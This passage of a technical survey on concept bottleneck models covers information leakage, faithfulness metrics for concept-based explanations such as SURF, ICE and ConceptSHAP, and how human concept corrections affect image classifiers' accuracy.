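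The localisation scores look very low partly because the parts are small. Based on the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list, an evenly spread heatmap would score about 0.07 on PartImageNet and 0.05 on Pascal-Part. The models scored roughly twice as high as that on PartImageNet, but hardly higher on Pascal-Part. The researchers also checked whether a concept's heatmap highlights similar-looking regions in different images. The average similarity was between 0.34 and 0.52, and they suspect that the models often respond to the whole object instead of the part.

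Alshami and colleagues conclude from the removal curves that soft models spread their evidence over more concepts than hard ones. The results strongly support this for the concept embedding model, but the standard and minimal bottlenecks are much closer to the hard models. On Pascal-Part, the standard bottleneck's accuracy fell as fast as any model's. The hard models' tiny areas under the curve on PartImageNet are also weak evidence, since a model that starts at 10% accuracy can't have an area much above 0.1.

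Discovered concepts have no true labels, so CBM-Bench measures whether each one responds to several different-looking things. It takes the 15 images that activate a concept most and checks whether the highlighted regions fall into separate visual groups. On everyday photographs from COCO, 33% to 65% of concepts had more than one group, depending on which of five models was tested. The lowest share came from a sparse autoencoder that learns concepts at several levels of detail. In a study with 45 people, this measure had a correlation of 0.51 with their judgements, compared with 0.18 for an earlier measure that relies on a language model's descriptions.

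### Adding the measures into one risk score

Alshami and colleagues combine some of these results into an intervention risk, meant to indicate how far a user can trust the effect of correcting a concept:

IR = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity),

where EPG is the localisation score. Soft models tended to have higher task accuracy and higher risk, and hard models the reverse.

The researchers justify the equal weights by noting that every term lies between 0 and 1. But a shared scale doesn't make a tenth of a point of leakage as harmful as a tenth of a point of poor localisation. Suppose model A has a leakage of 0.05 and an EPG of 0.15, model B has a leakage of 0.25 and an EPG of 0.40, and both have a purity of 0.5. The risk is 1.40 for A and 1.35 for B, so B looks slightly safer. If leakage counts double, the risk is 1.45 for A and 1.60 for B, so A looks safer.

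The terms also have the problems of the measures they are built from. EPG changes with the heatmap method. Purity can't get near 1 when concepts are rare, so even a perfect model would have a risk well above zero. Alshami and colleagues call the score a heuristic, report its parts separately and suggest that users fix their own weights before testing. They don't check the total against what happens when someone corrects the concepts. Of the three terms, only leakage has that kind of support, from Parisini and colleagues' correlations.

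### Is some leakage worth having?

The hard models on PartImageNet hardly leak, and they get nine answers out of ten wrong. Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage under these conditions leads to models nobody would use. (Espinosa Zarlenga also led the work on concept embedding models, which are among the main targets of the criticism.)

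The paper doesn't defend all leakage. It defends what it calls benign leakage, which requires that the model's internal representation of the concepts has two parts: one that changes when a user corrects a concept, and a remainder R that doesn't. Two conditions must then hold:

- **Sufficiency:** R supplies all the information about the answer that the true concepts lack, or I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), where x is the input.
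- **Localisation:** whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that the user can change. (This concerns the place in the representation, not in the image.)

The detector that scores "striped" as 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for tigers fails this test. Its single score encodes both the concept and the class, so a user who sets it to 1 erases the information that distinguishes the two animals. If the model instead gave "striped" a score of 1 for both and encoded the class in a separate neuron, the leakage would be benign.

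To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the answer when all the predicted concepts are replaced by their true values. The model then has to learn to answer by combining the true concepts with whatever else it needs. The proof covers only sufficiency, and localisation is a hypothesis based on the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest available solution, which here is to use the concept values where they already are.

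The main experiments use CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed neurons beside the 22 concepts, which gave it ample room to leak:

| | Bottleneck with separately trained parts | 500 unnamed neurons and the new training term |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Chance of scoring an image with a concept above one without | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model was far more accurate than the non-leaky one, predicted the concepts about equally well, and responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two separately trained copies of the non-leaky model. Without the new training term, only 2.0 matched.

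This is good evidence that the leaky model used the named concepts sensibly, but the five largest weights don't show how much of the answer came from elsewhere. Five concepts with weights of 1 can contribute at most 5 to a total, while 500 neurons with weights of 0.1 and similar activations can contribute 50. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests the unnamed neurons mattered a lot. Debot and Marra's test, which removes the side channel and counts the answers that change, would have measured their effect directly.

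Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either. I think this confuses the reasons for the true label with the reasons for the model's prediction. A hard bottleneck with too few concepts can't explain why the bird really is a Le Conte's sparrow, but it can completely explain why the model gave its answer, because the label predictor received only the concepts. A leaky model gives up some of that completeness for better answers, and whether this is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for. The paper is right that critics of leakage often call it "uninterpretable" without saying what would count as evidence.

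The two sides also disagree about what a good response to corrections proves. Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as a practical test of whether a model reasons with its concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that embedding models can pass this test while leaking heavily. These models see corrections during training, and each correction selects the vector that matches the true label. On CUB and one artificial dataset, the matching vectors had come to carry more information about the answer than the non-matching ones, so a correction could improve the answer by adding information beyond the concept itself. This can't happen in the model with 500 unnamed neurons, where a corrected concept is a plain yes or no, so that model is a better example of benign leakage than the embedding models are.

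For an incomplete concept list, Parisini and colleagues instead advise developers to train several label predictors on the true concepts before building anything else. If even the most flexible predictor does badly and no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model with that data.

This seems too strict for a bird guide, where a partial explanation with 73% accuracy is surely better than a full one with 48%. The choice is harder in medicine. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts, such as a ruler that happens to appear beside melanomas, but leaves them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Shortcuts are a general problem, but catching them is one reason to use a concept model. A model that stored "ruler" in an unnamed neuron could still predict its named concepts accurately, give them sensible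 weights and respond well when a doctor corrected them.

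## How can we tell whether an explanation matches the model's computation?

We can test an explanation such as "+4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table" by adding up the numbers for the objects in a photograph and comparing the total with the network's own score. If the two are usually close, the explanation accounts for most of what the network does with such photographs. If they are far apart, it omits something important or gets it wrong.

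Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, build their definition of faithfulness on this idea. A surrogate s computes an output from the explanation E(x), and a distance d measures how far that output is from the model's. The error of the explanation is

the average of d(model(x), s(E(x))) over all inputs x.

An error of zero means the explanation reproduces every output. The error depends on the surrogate, the distance and the inputs, and researchers have made different choices for all three.

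An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its computation, as the example of the dogs in Pascal's corn fields illustrates. Discovery methods reduce this problem by taking the concept scores from the network's own activations instead of from human labels. The comparison between the explanation and the model then covers only the steps from those activations to the output.

### Removing concepts

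Most discovery methods were introduced with a deletion test, which removes the most important concepts first, as the removal curves in CBM-Bench do. If stripes matter most to the zebra score, removing them should lower it most. *FACE* (2025) summarises the result as the area above the accuracy curve. It also runs the test in reverse, starting with every concept set to zero and adding them back.

Kumar and Ahuja found that nearly every method had its own version of the test. The table includes CDISCO, which finds concept directions with a standard matrix decomposition, and HU-MCD, a variant of MCD that starts from image segments.

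| Method | What the researchers delete | How | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Paint them grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Fill the gap with plausible content | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Make the network skip the region | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Paint them grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Network weights | Set them to zero | Accuracy |
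| CRAFT | Concept scores | Set them to zero | Score of the class |

These versions can disagree because a concept can be "removed" in different ways. Suppose a concept has a score of 5.5 in one picture, an average score of 5 in the training data, and a weight of 2. Setting the concept's score to zero lowers the class score by 11, but setting it to the average lowers the class score by only 1. Zero is a natural choice if it means the concept is absent, but for a property such as brightness, it may be an extreme value that no real picture has.

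The classifier in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) divides a signal into short stretches and gives each stretch a share for every concept, which measures how strongly it belongs to that concept. The shares for each stretch add up to 1. The deletion test replaces them with zeros, equal shares for every concept, or the average shares from the training data. Only the zeros don't add up to 1, so they give the classifier a kind of input that never occurred in training.

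Unrealistic inputs make most deletion tests hard to interpret, as they do masking tests of grounding. If a grey hole replaces part of a zebra, the score could drop because stripes are missing or because the hole looks strange. Kumar and Ahuja also cite earlier work in which researchers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its dependence on features it shouldn't have used.

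*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unlike its training data. But this produces a different model, which can learn from the shape of the removed region. If a zebra is cut out of a picture, for example, the outline of the gap is a good clue that the picture showed a zebra. ROAD, which exposed this problem, fills in the missing content instead of retraining. The paper's own method generates a new input without the content in question and compares the effect with that of an equal number of random deletions.

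Even if concepts could be deleted perfectly, the deletion test would check only how an explanation ranks them. Suppose stripes contribute 5 to a zebra score of 8, the mane 2 and the grass 1. Deleting them in that order lowers the score from 8 to 3, then to 1, then to 0. An explanation that gives their importances as 50, 2 and 1 produces the same curve, although it understates the mane's importance relative to the stripes.

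Some importance measures are also too slow for long concept lists. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried CRAFT's measure with 8,192 to 16,384 concepts. They reduced one setting from 32 to 4 to save time, but still needed more than 32,000 runs per image.

### Rebuilding the output

We can also leave the input unchanged, compute an output from the explanation, and compare it with the model's output. ICE rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the network's original last layer. The ICE paper reports how often the resulting top class matches the model's, and how much the score for the correct class differs from the model's score, as a fraction of the model's score.

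Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, train a small neural network to turn concept scores back into activations. The rest of the original model then makes a prediction from them. The resulting completeness score is

(accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

If the model is 95% accurate, predictions from the concept scores are 80% accurate, and guessing is 1% accurate, completeness is (0.80 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or about 0.84. This is a different quantity from the completeness of a bottleneck model's concept list.

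Yeh and colleagues illustrate the completeness score with a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its yes-or-no concepts are present. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess the answer, so that set of concepts scores 0. Adding the missing concept raises the score to 1. TCAV could overlook all of these concepts because none of them consistently changes the answer in one direction.

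Their method ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts. Each concept's share is the average amount it adds to the score when it joins the list, taken over every order in which the concepts could join. In the example, only the last concept to join changes the score, so with ten concepts each one gets 0.1.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders more often report how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the activations. This can be misleading, because errors of the same size can have very different effects on the model's output. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and the class score depends only on the second number. The reconstructions (9, 1) and (10, 0) both have a squared error of 1, but only (10, 0) erases the number that determines the score.

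### A surrogate that a reader could follow

Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should meet three requirements:

1. It should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a reader does in their head. If getting from the explanation to the output takes a neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its answer.
2. It should use every part of the explanation. Readers usually see an importance for each concept, so wrong importances should increase the error.
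3. The error should cover all the classes, not only the predicted or correct one.

They find that the measures from ICE and ConceptSHAP meet none of these criteria. Both rebuild the activations, leave out the concept importances, and cover only one class per image.

Their own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), is a weighted sum. For class i,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the picture and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. The model's last layer has the same form. It computes a class score as h · fᵢ (plus a constant), where h is the list of activations and fᵢ holds the class's weights. This equals the length of fᵢ times the amount of h that points along fᵢ. The last layer is therefore already an explanation with one concept per class, whose importance is the length of fᵢ.

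SURF reports two errors. The first compares the logits, which are the class scores before the model converts them to probabilities:

logit error = (1/C) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

where C is the number of classes. The other compares the probabilities:

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|.

Both are averages over the test images, and the probability error runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model gives two classes logits of 2.0 and 0.5, and the surrogate gives 2.0 and 1.8. They agree on the top class, so a measure based on agreement would give the explanation a perfect score. But the logit error is (0 + 1.3)/2 = 0.65. The model's probability for the top class is 82% and the surrogate's is 55%, a probability error of 0.27, so the explanation understates the model's confidence.

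Logit error and probability error each make up for a weakness in the other. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 0.65 may be large for one model and small for another. Probabilities do have a fixed scale, but when one class has a much higher logit than the rest, large errors in the other logits barely change the probabilities.

### A check with random explanations

There are no known correct faithfulness scores to test a measure against, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose faithfulness ranking they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that recognises the 101 object classes of Caltech-101. The perfect explanation was the model's last layer, rewritten as directions and importances. For a worse explanation, they replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and for the worst, they also made the directions random. Each cell gives the agreement on the top class,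 followed by the probability error.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5% / 0.862 | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 |
| Random directions and importances | 1.3% / 0.883 | 3.3% / 0.882 | 97.6% / 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate can't detect random importances because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate ranks the random explanation far above the perfect one. Its small neural network has about a million adjustable weights, so the result may reflect the training as much as the explanation. When the researchers trained it to minimise a different error, agreement was about 6% for both the perfect and the random explanation. This measure is hard to rely on because it can change so much with the training objective.

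With random importances, the surrogate picked the model's class 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities were nearly as wrong as those from a completely random explanation. Agreement on the top class can therefore be weak evidence that an explanation matches the model's computation.

SURF had an advantage in this check because the perfect explanation is the last layer in exactly the form that SURF uses, so its error under SURF had to be zero. The check reveals real faults in the other two measures, but it doesn't show that SURF would correctly rank two realistic explanations.

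### Seven discovery methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, each with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder also had 505 concepts in total, but it shared them among all the classes and used five at a time. The last column is for a second network, which predicts facial attributes on CelebA, and shows the share of attributes for which the surrogate's prediction matched the network's.

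| Method | Same top class | Logit error | Probability error | CelebA agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 | 50.7% |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 | 76.1% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 | 19.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 | 51.0% |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 | 96.6% |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 | 81.9% |

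CRAFT agreed with the model's top class 90.6% of the time, yet its probability error of 0.878 was almost the same as the 0.883 for random directions and importances. The sparse autoencoder did best, but its error of 0.195 still means about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. In a third test, on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, a substantial gap given that the network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years on average.

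The ranking changed somewhat with the network. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two older networks, VGG11 (0.567) and InceptionV3 (0.226). But on VGG11 it matched the network's top class only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, and they give two reasons. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, but the surrogate has to compute a score for every class on every picture. The concepts found for "piano" therefore also have to describe photographs of crabs. Second, most of the methods don't look for concepts that reproduce the model's logits. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that preserve accuracy, while ICE, MCD and HU-MCD recover the logits only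 by adding back a remainder that no concept describes. The benchmark leaves out this remainder because readers never see it.

A third likely reason is that the importances in several methods were not designed as weights in a sum. ICE uses TCAV scores, which ignore the size of an effect. CRAFT's importances measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept. Multiplying concept scores by such numbers can put the total on the wrong scale. If an explanation gave logits of 0.20 and 0.05 where the model gives 2.0 and 0.5, the logits would be in the right proportion, but the probability error would be 0.28. MCD, by contrast, sets the importances to the last layer's weights along each concept direction, as SURF requires.

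This may also explain why CRAFT does worse than guessing on CelebA. Its concept scores and importances can't be negative, so their sum can almost never indicate that an attribute is absent, even though most attributes are absent from most faces.

The surrogate's scores differ from the model's in more than scale. The researchers also compared how the two ranked all 101 classes, which doesn't change if every score shrinks by the same factor. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07 for CRAFT, 0.09 for ICE and 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder. The complaint about importances also still holds, because a reader shown numbers that don't sum to anything meaningful needs some other way to get from them to the prediction.

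### More concepts don't always help

Explanations with more concepts were not reliably more faithful in Kumar and Ahuja's tests. As the number of concepts increased, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and they soon levelled off.

Adding concepts to the sum makes it more accurate only if their weights are right. If the importances are all positive and too large, each new concept pushes the total further from the model's score. Developers had mostly chosen the number of concepts arbitrarily, using 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the point where the error levels off, since people can keep only a few items in mind.

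The number of concepts can understate how much a reader has to follow. An MCD concept may span many directions, and the surrogate needs a separate number for each of them. This lets five concepts capture more of the model, but the reader then has to add up more than five terms. That should count against MCD under Kumar and Ahuja's own first requirement.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where the step to the output is linear, so it can't evaluate explanations of earlier layers or show how the network turned pixels into activations. A linear surrogate also favours explanations in which concepts contribute additively. For the model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present, a correct explanation in words would score poorly, because no weighted sum of the concepts can reproduce that rule.

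An explanation can have a low error and still be uninformative. The perfect explanation in the sanity check has one concept per class, so it amounts to "this is a piano because it looks like a piano". Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a test of whether people understand the concepts.

### Is a bottleneck model faithful by construction?

A bottleneck model doesn't need a separate surrogate, because its label predictor already computes the answer from the concept scores. Researchers can still check whether the few concepts they show to a user are the ones that matter. Shi and colleagues tested sufficiency by keeping only the top concepts, which should leave accuracy high, and comprehensiveness by removing them, which should make accuracy fall sharply. As a control, they kept or removed the same number of concepts, chosen at random from those that supported the prediction.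 Each cell gives the accuracy for the top concepts, then for the random ones.

| Number of concepts | ImageNet, kept | ImageNet, removed | CUB, kept | CUB, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% / 18.3% | 59.9% / 74.5% | 40.4% / 19.2% | 43.2% / 58.8% |
| 3 | 79.2% / 54.9% | 12.9% / 47.8% | 72.6% / 57.2% | 7.6% / 27.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% / 76.4% | 3.9% / 22.1% | 76.5% / 75.0% | 2.0% / 8.5% |

The model was right 81.7% of the time on ImageNet and 76.5% on CUB when it used all its concepts. Three concepts were therefore enough for most predictions, and they mattered much more than three random ones. The random control is quite demanding because only about ten concepts support a typical prediction, so a random choice will often include some of the top ones.

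The result for five concepts is less impressive than it looks, because this model adds up only the five largest contributions to each class. Keeping the top five therefore leaves the winning class's total almost unchanged. The other classes can hardly gain from losing concepts, so the prediction nearly always stays the same. Removing the top concepts is also a one-sided test, since it takes away the strongest evidence for the winning class and may leave much of the evidence for other classes in place. Setting concepts to zero is less of a problem here than in an ordinary network, because most of this model's concept scores are already zero.

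These tests concern the step from concept scores to the answer. Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for faithfulness checks, which is true for that step. SURF's error for a linear label predictor would be zero even if the concept layer consisted of random directions with names attached.

A bottleneck model is faithful by construction only in the step from concept scores to prediction. The concept scores themselves are usually computed from the image by a large network that is no easier to understand than any other. The networks that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built also trace the concept scores back to the pixels. In most other designs, users have to trust that a score of 0.9 for "striped" is related to stripes.

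Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two warning signs that this trust is misplaced. One, for models that learned their concepts from a separate set of images, is a large gap between the activations of those images and the activations of the task images. To estimate the gap, they train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On artificial images of simple shapes, the estimate correlated with the errors in the concept scores at above 0.9. It is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task images.

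When labels come from an AI model, the other warning sign is a strong correlation between the labeller's mistakes and the backbone's activations. Random mistakes did little harm in the researchers' experiment, where the concept scores were still 98% accurate with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Consistent mistakes, such as labelling every patch of water "boat", are worse because the concept layer can learn them. The researchers therefore measured this correlation for each labeller.

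| Source of labels | Correlation of mistakes with activations | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.142 | 85% | 4% |
| CLIP | 0.152 | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 0.155 | 58% | 78% |

Grounding DINO scores best on the first two measures and by far the worst on the last. It had trouble detecting anything in drawings of shapes, so the model trained on its labels probably learned to predict "absent" for many concepts. Those predictions are usually correct, because each shape has only one colour and one texture, but they leave nothing to identify the shape by. The correlations are also so similar that they are a weak basis for choosing a labeller.

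### When measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that when two measures of faithfulness rank explanations differently, often neither measure is wrong. They study explanations that score or select the input features behind a single prediction, not concept explanations, but many of the tests are the same.

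A measure of whether an explanation matches the model's computation can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Eight published measures fit this description and fall into three groups. Some check whether the importances predict how much the model's score changes. Others check whether the score falls when the important features are disturbed. The rest check whether the important features are enough to keep the score high, or whether the score stays the same when the other features change.

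The researchers constructed a small model to show how these can conflict. It has four features and a score of 20 when all of them are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different importances:

| Importances | Average squared error in the predicted drops | Score lost when only the top two stay | Score lost when the top two go |
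|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure (in bold). The importances 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature. But keeping only the first two features loses 19 of the 20 points, because they achieve almost nothing without the others. All the numbers in the table are correct, and the measures differ because "these features matter most" can mean that removing each one has a large effect, that they are enough for the prediction, or that they are necessary for it.

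Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on what people will use the explanation for. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor. A notice limited to two reasons would then list the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

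Ranking the reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. A penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither factor would appear on the notice.

The same reasoning helps with concept explanations. The HU-MCD paper reported that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD in a deletion test, while Kumar and Ahuja found that MCD had the lower error once the explanations contained many concepts. Both results can be right, because the deletion test measures which concepts the prediction depends on and the error measures how well the explanation reproduces the scores of all the classes. A doctor who wants to know which finding drove a diagnosis needs something like a deletion test with realistic changes, while someone who wants to predict the model's outputs needs a surrogate with a low error.

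Some disagreements can't be justified by any reasonable purpose. For example, ConceptSHAP's surrogate ranked random directions above the model's own last layer.

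## When does correcting a model's concepts improve its answers?

In the sparrow example, correcting one concept switched the model's answer to the right species. But corrections don't always help, and some make the answers worse.

Researchers seldom test corrections with people. Usually, a program replaces some of the predicted concepts with the dataset's labels and recomputes the answer, a method Koh and colleagues introduced. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* still uses this method. The program randomly picks groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, and the researchers plot accuracy against the number of groups corrected.

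This program never makes a mistake, and on CUB its species-wide labels include the right belly colour even when the belly is out of sight. A birdwatcher could only supply that colour by recognising the species first. Shin, Jo and colleagues examined this practice in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Correcting every concept with species-wide labels reduced the error to zero, but correcting random or uncertain concepts with each photograph's own labels didn't reduce it at all. On SkinCon's skin lesions, the error was still about 29% after every concept was corrected.

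Even an accurate correction can make a model's answer worse. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A model that learned the species-wide label may fail to recognise a white-bellied tern if someone correctly tells it that the underparts are white. Marking hidden body parts as "absent", a common shortcut, is worse. When Shin and colleagues did this on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

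### Choosing which concept to correct

Checking 112 concepts for every bird is tedious, so a model needs a policy for choosing which ones a person should check. The table applies five policies to the sparrow example, in which the detector scored the striped chest 0.1, the white throat 0.9 and the warm-coloured eyebrow 0.2. The weights on these concepts are 3, 1 and −2, respectively.

| Policy | Corrects first | Needs to know | Choice for the sparrow |
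|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any concept | Nothing | Any of the three |
| Most uncertain | The score closest to 0.5 | Concept scores | Eyebrow |
| Most influential | The largest score times weight | Scores and weights | Throat |
| Largest expected change | The concept most likely to move the answer a long way | Scores, and a trial run of the label predictor for each possible value | Chest |
| Largest error | The score furthest from the truth | The true values | Chest |

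The last policy is only a yardstick, because someone who knew the true values wouldn't need to choose. The expected change for a concept with score p is

(1 − p) D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + p D(ŷ₁, ŷ),

where ŷ is the current prediction, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with the concept set to 0 and 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It comes to 0.074 for the chest, 0.048 for the eyebrow and 0.008 for the throat. The detector thinks stripes unlikely, but if they are there, the answer changes completely.

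On CUB, Shin and colleagues halved the error by correcting 12 concepts when they started with the most uncertain, compared with 43 when they chose at random. On SkinCon, choosing concepts by the expected change in the model's answer worked best, though its lead over random choice was smaller. Choosing by uncertainty works poorly when the images are very noisy, because the detector's confidence then has little to do with whether it is right.

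The extra computation for expected change adds little time. It needs 226 runs of the label predictor for 112 concepts, which takes about 7 milliseconds at 0.03 milliseconds per run, while a person took about 0.7 seconds to label one CUB concept. Sharing a budget of corrections across a whole batch of photographs, so that the hard photographs got more corrections, also helped.

Correcting concepts in a fixed order can work too. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the concepts once, favouring those that are informative about the answer and don't repeat each other, and reports needing about a tenth as many corrections as unordered models. It also trains a separate label predictor for each list length. With the first 16 concepts corrected, the predictor trained on those 16 reached 88.7%. The predictor for all 112 concepts reached 83.0%, because it received a mixture of corrected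 yes-or-no values and graded scores that it hadn't been trained on.

Correcting only some of a set of linked concepts can leave the rest inconsistent with them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that judges how brain tumours respond to treatment. A tumour's measurements determine its percentage change in size, which determines whether it has crossed a threshold. When the researchers corrected more than two randomly chosen concepts, the model did worse than with no corrections. The stochastic bottleneck models described earlier are meant to avoid this by updating related concepts after each correction.

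### Robots with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the labels or a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built a task in which they knew the true rule. The model classifies small pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". Five features, such as a round head and a closed mouth, add 6 points each. Pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A robot with more than 16.5 points is almost always a Glorp, with some randomness near that threshold.

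An ordinary network got 88% right. The table shows the accuracy of the standard bottleneck model with five concept sets when a program supplies the true concept values. For the last three sets, the researchers used the label-free design. The program corrects a robot's concepts only if the chance of changing its answer is above 20%, so "all" in the table means all the concepts of those robots.

| Concept set | No corrections | One concept | Up to three | All |
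|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| 12 concepts that annotators would list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| 12 concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| 12 words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

With the right concepts, nearly all of the gain came from the first correction. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and the detector could only guess whether a robot had knees, so knees were usually the concept to correct. Most of the remaining gap to 100% comes from elbows, which the researchers left off the list of concepts. Elbows determine the type of about one robot in six, so a model that ignores them can reach only about 93% accuracy.

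The second set is incomplete in a less obvious way. The robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures show only six kinds. Annotators working from those pictures would list the six kinds but not "pointy". In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four kinds. All six foot concepts are absent from these robots, so correcting those concepts doesn't reveal whether the feet are pointy. After all the corrections, the model was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. Its accuracy never reached that of the ordinary network.

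Models that pass on more than the listed concepts could in principle make up for this, but none of the three that the researchers tested did better than the ordinary network. The concept embedding model's vectors contained information about the shape of the unfamiliar feet. A classifier trained on robots with those feet could identify the shape from the vectors with 99% accuracy, but classifiers trained on the familiar robots reached only 30% to 90%. The label predictor had also been trained on the familiar robots, so it made little use of the information.

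In the probabilistic model, by contrast, the learned vectors for "knees present" and "knees absent" were almost identical, because training had fitted them to a detector that couldn't recognise knees. A correction swaps in one of these two vectors, so correcting knees could change little. This problem matters most when the important cases are rare. Under another rule, which made 87.5% of the robots Glorps, the probabilistic model called every robot a Glorp. Correcting up to three concepts left its accuracy at 87.2%, while the standard bottleneck's rose from 83.9% to 96.6%.

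Correcting concepts can produce high accuracy even with an incomplete concept list if the model has a side channel, which passes unnamed image features to the label predictor, and the test images resemble the training images. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports more than 90% accuracy on CUB with an incomplete list after every listed concept was corrected automatically. But nobody can correct the unnamed features. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with a side channel can't recover their accuracy on unfamiliar images, even with every concept corrected. In its own test on very noisy inputs, corrections restored the accuracy of models whose label predictor had the same form as the true rule.

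### Why true values can lower accuracy

Correcting the model's concepts surprisingly reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, which is close to guessing. CLIP's labels are often wrong, so the label predictor may have learned to rely on wrong values. To test whether this fully explained the drop, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment, but instead of the true values they supplied the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no.

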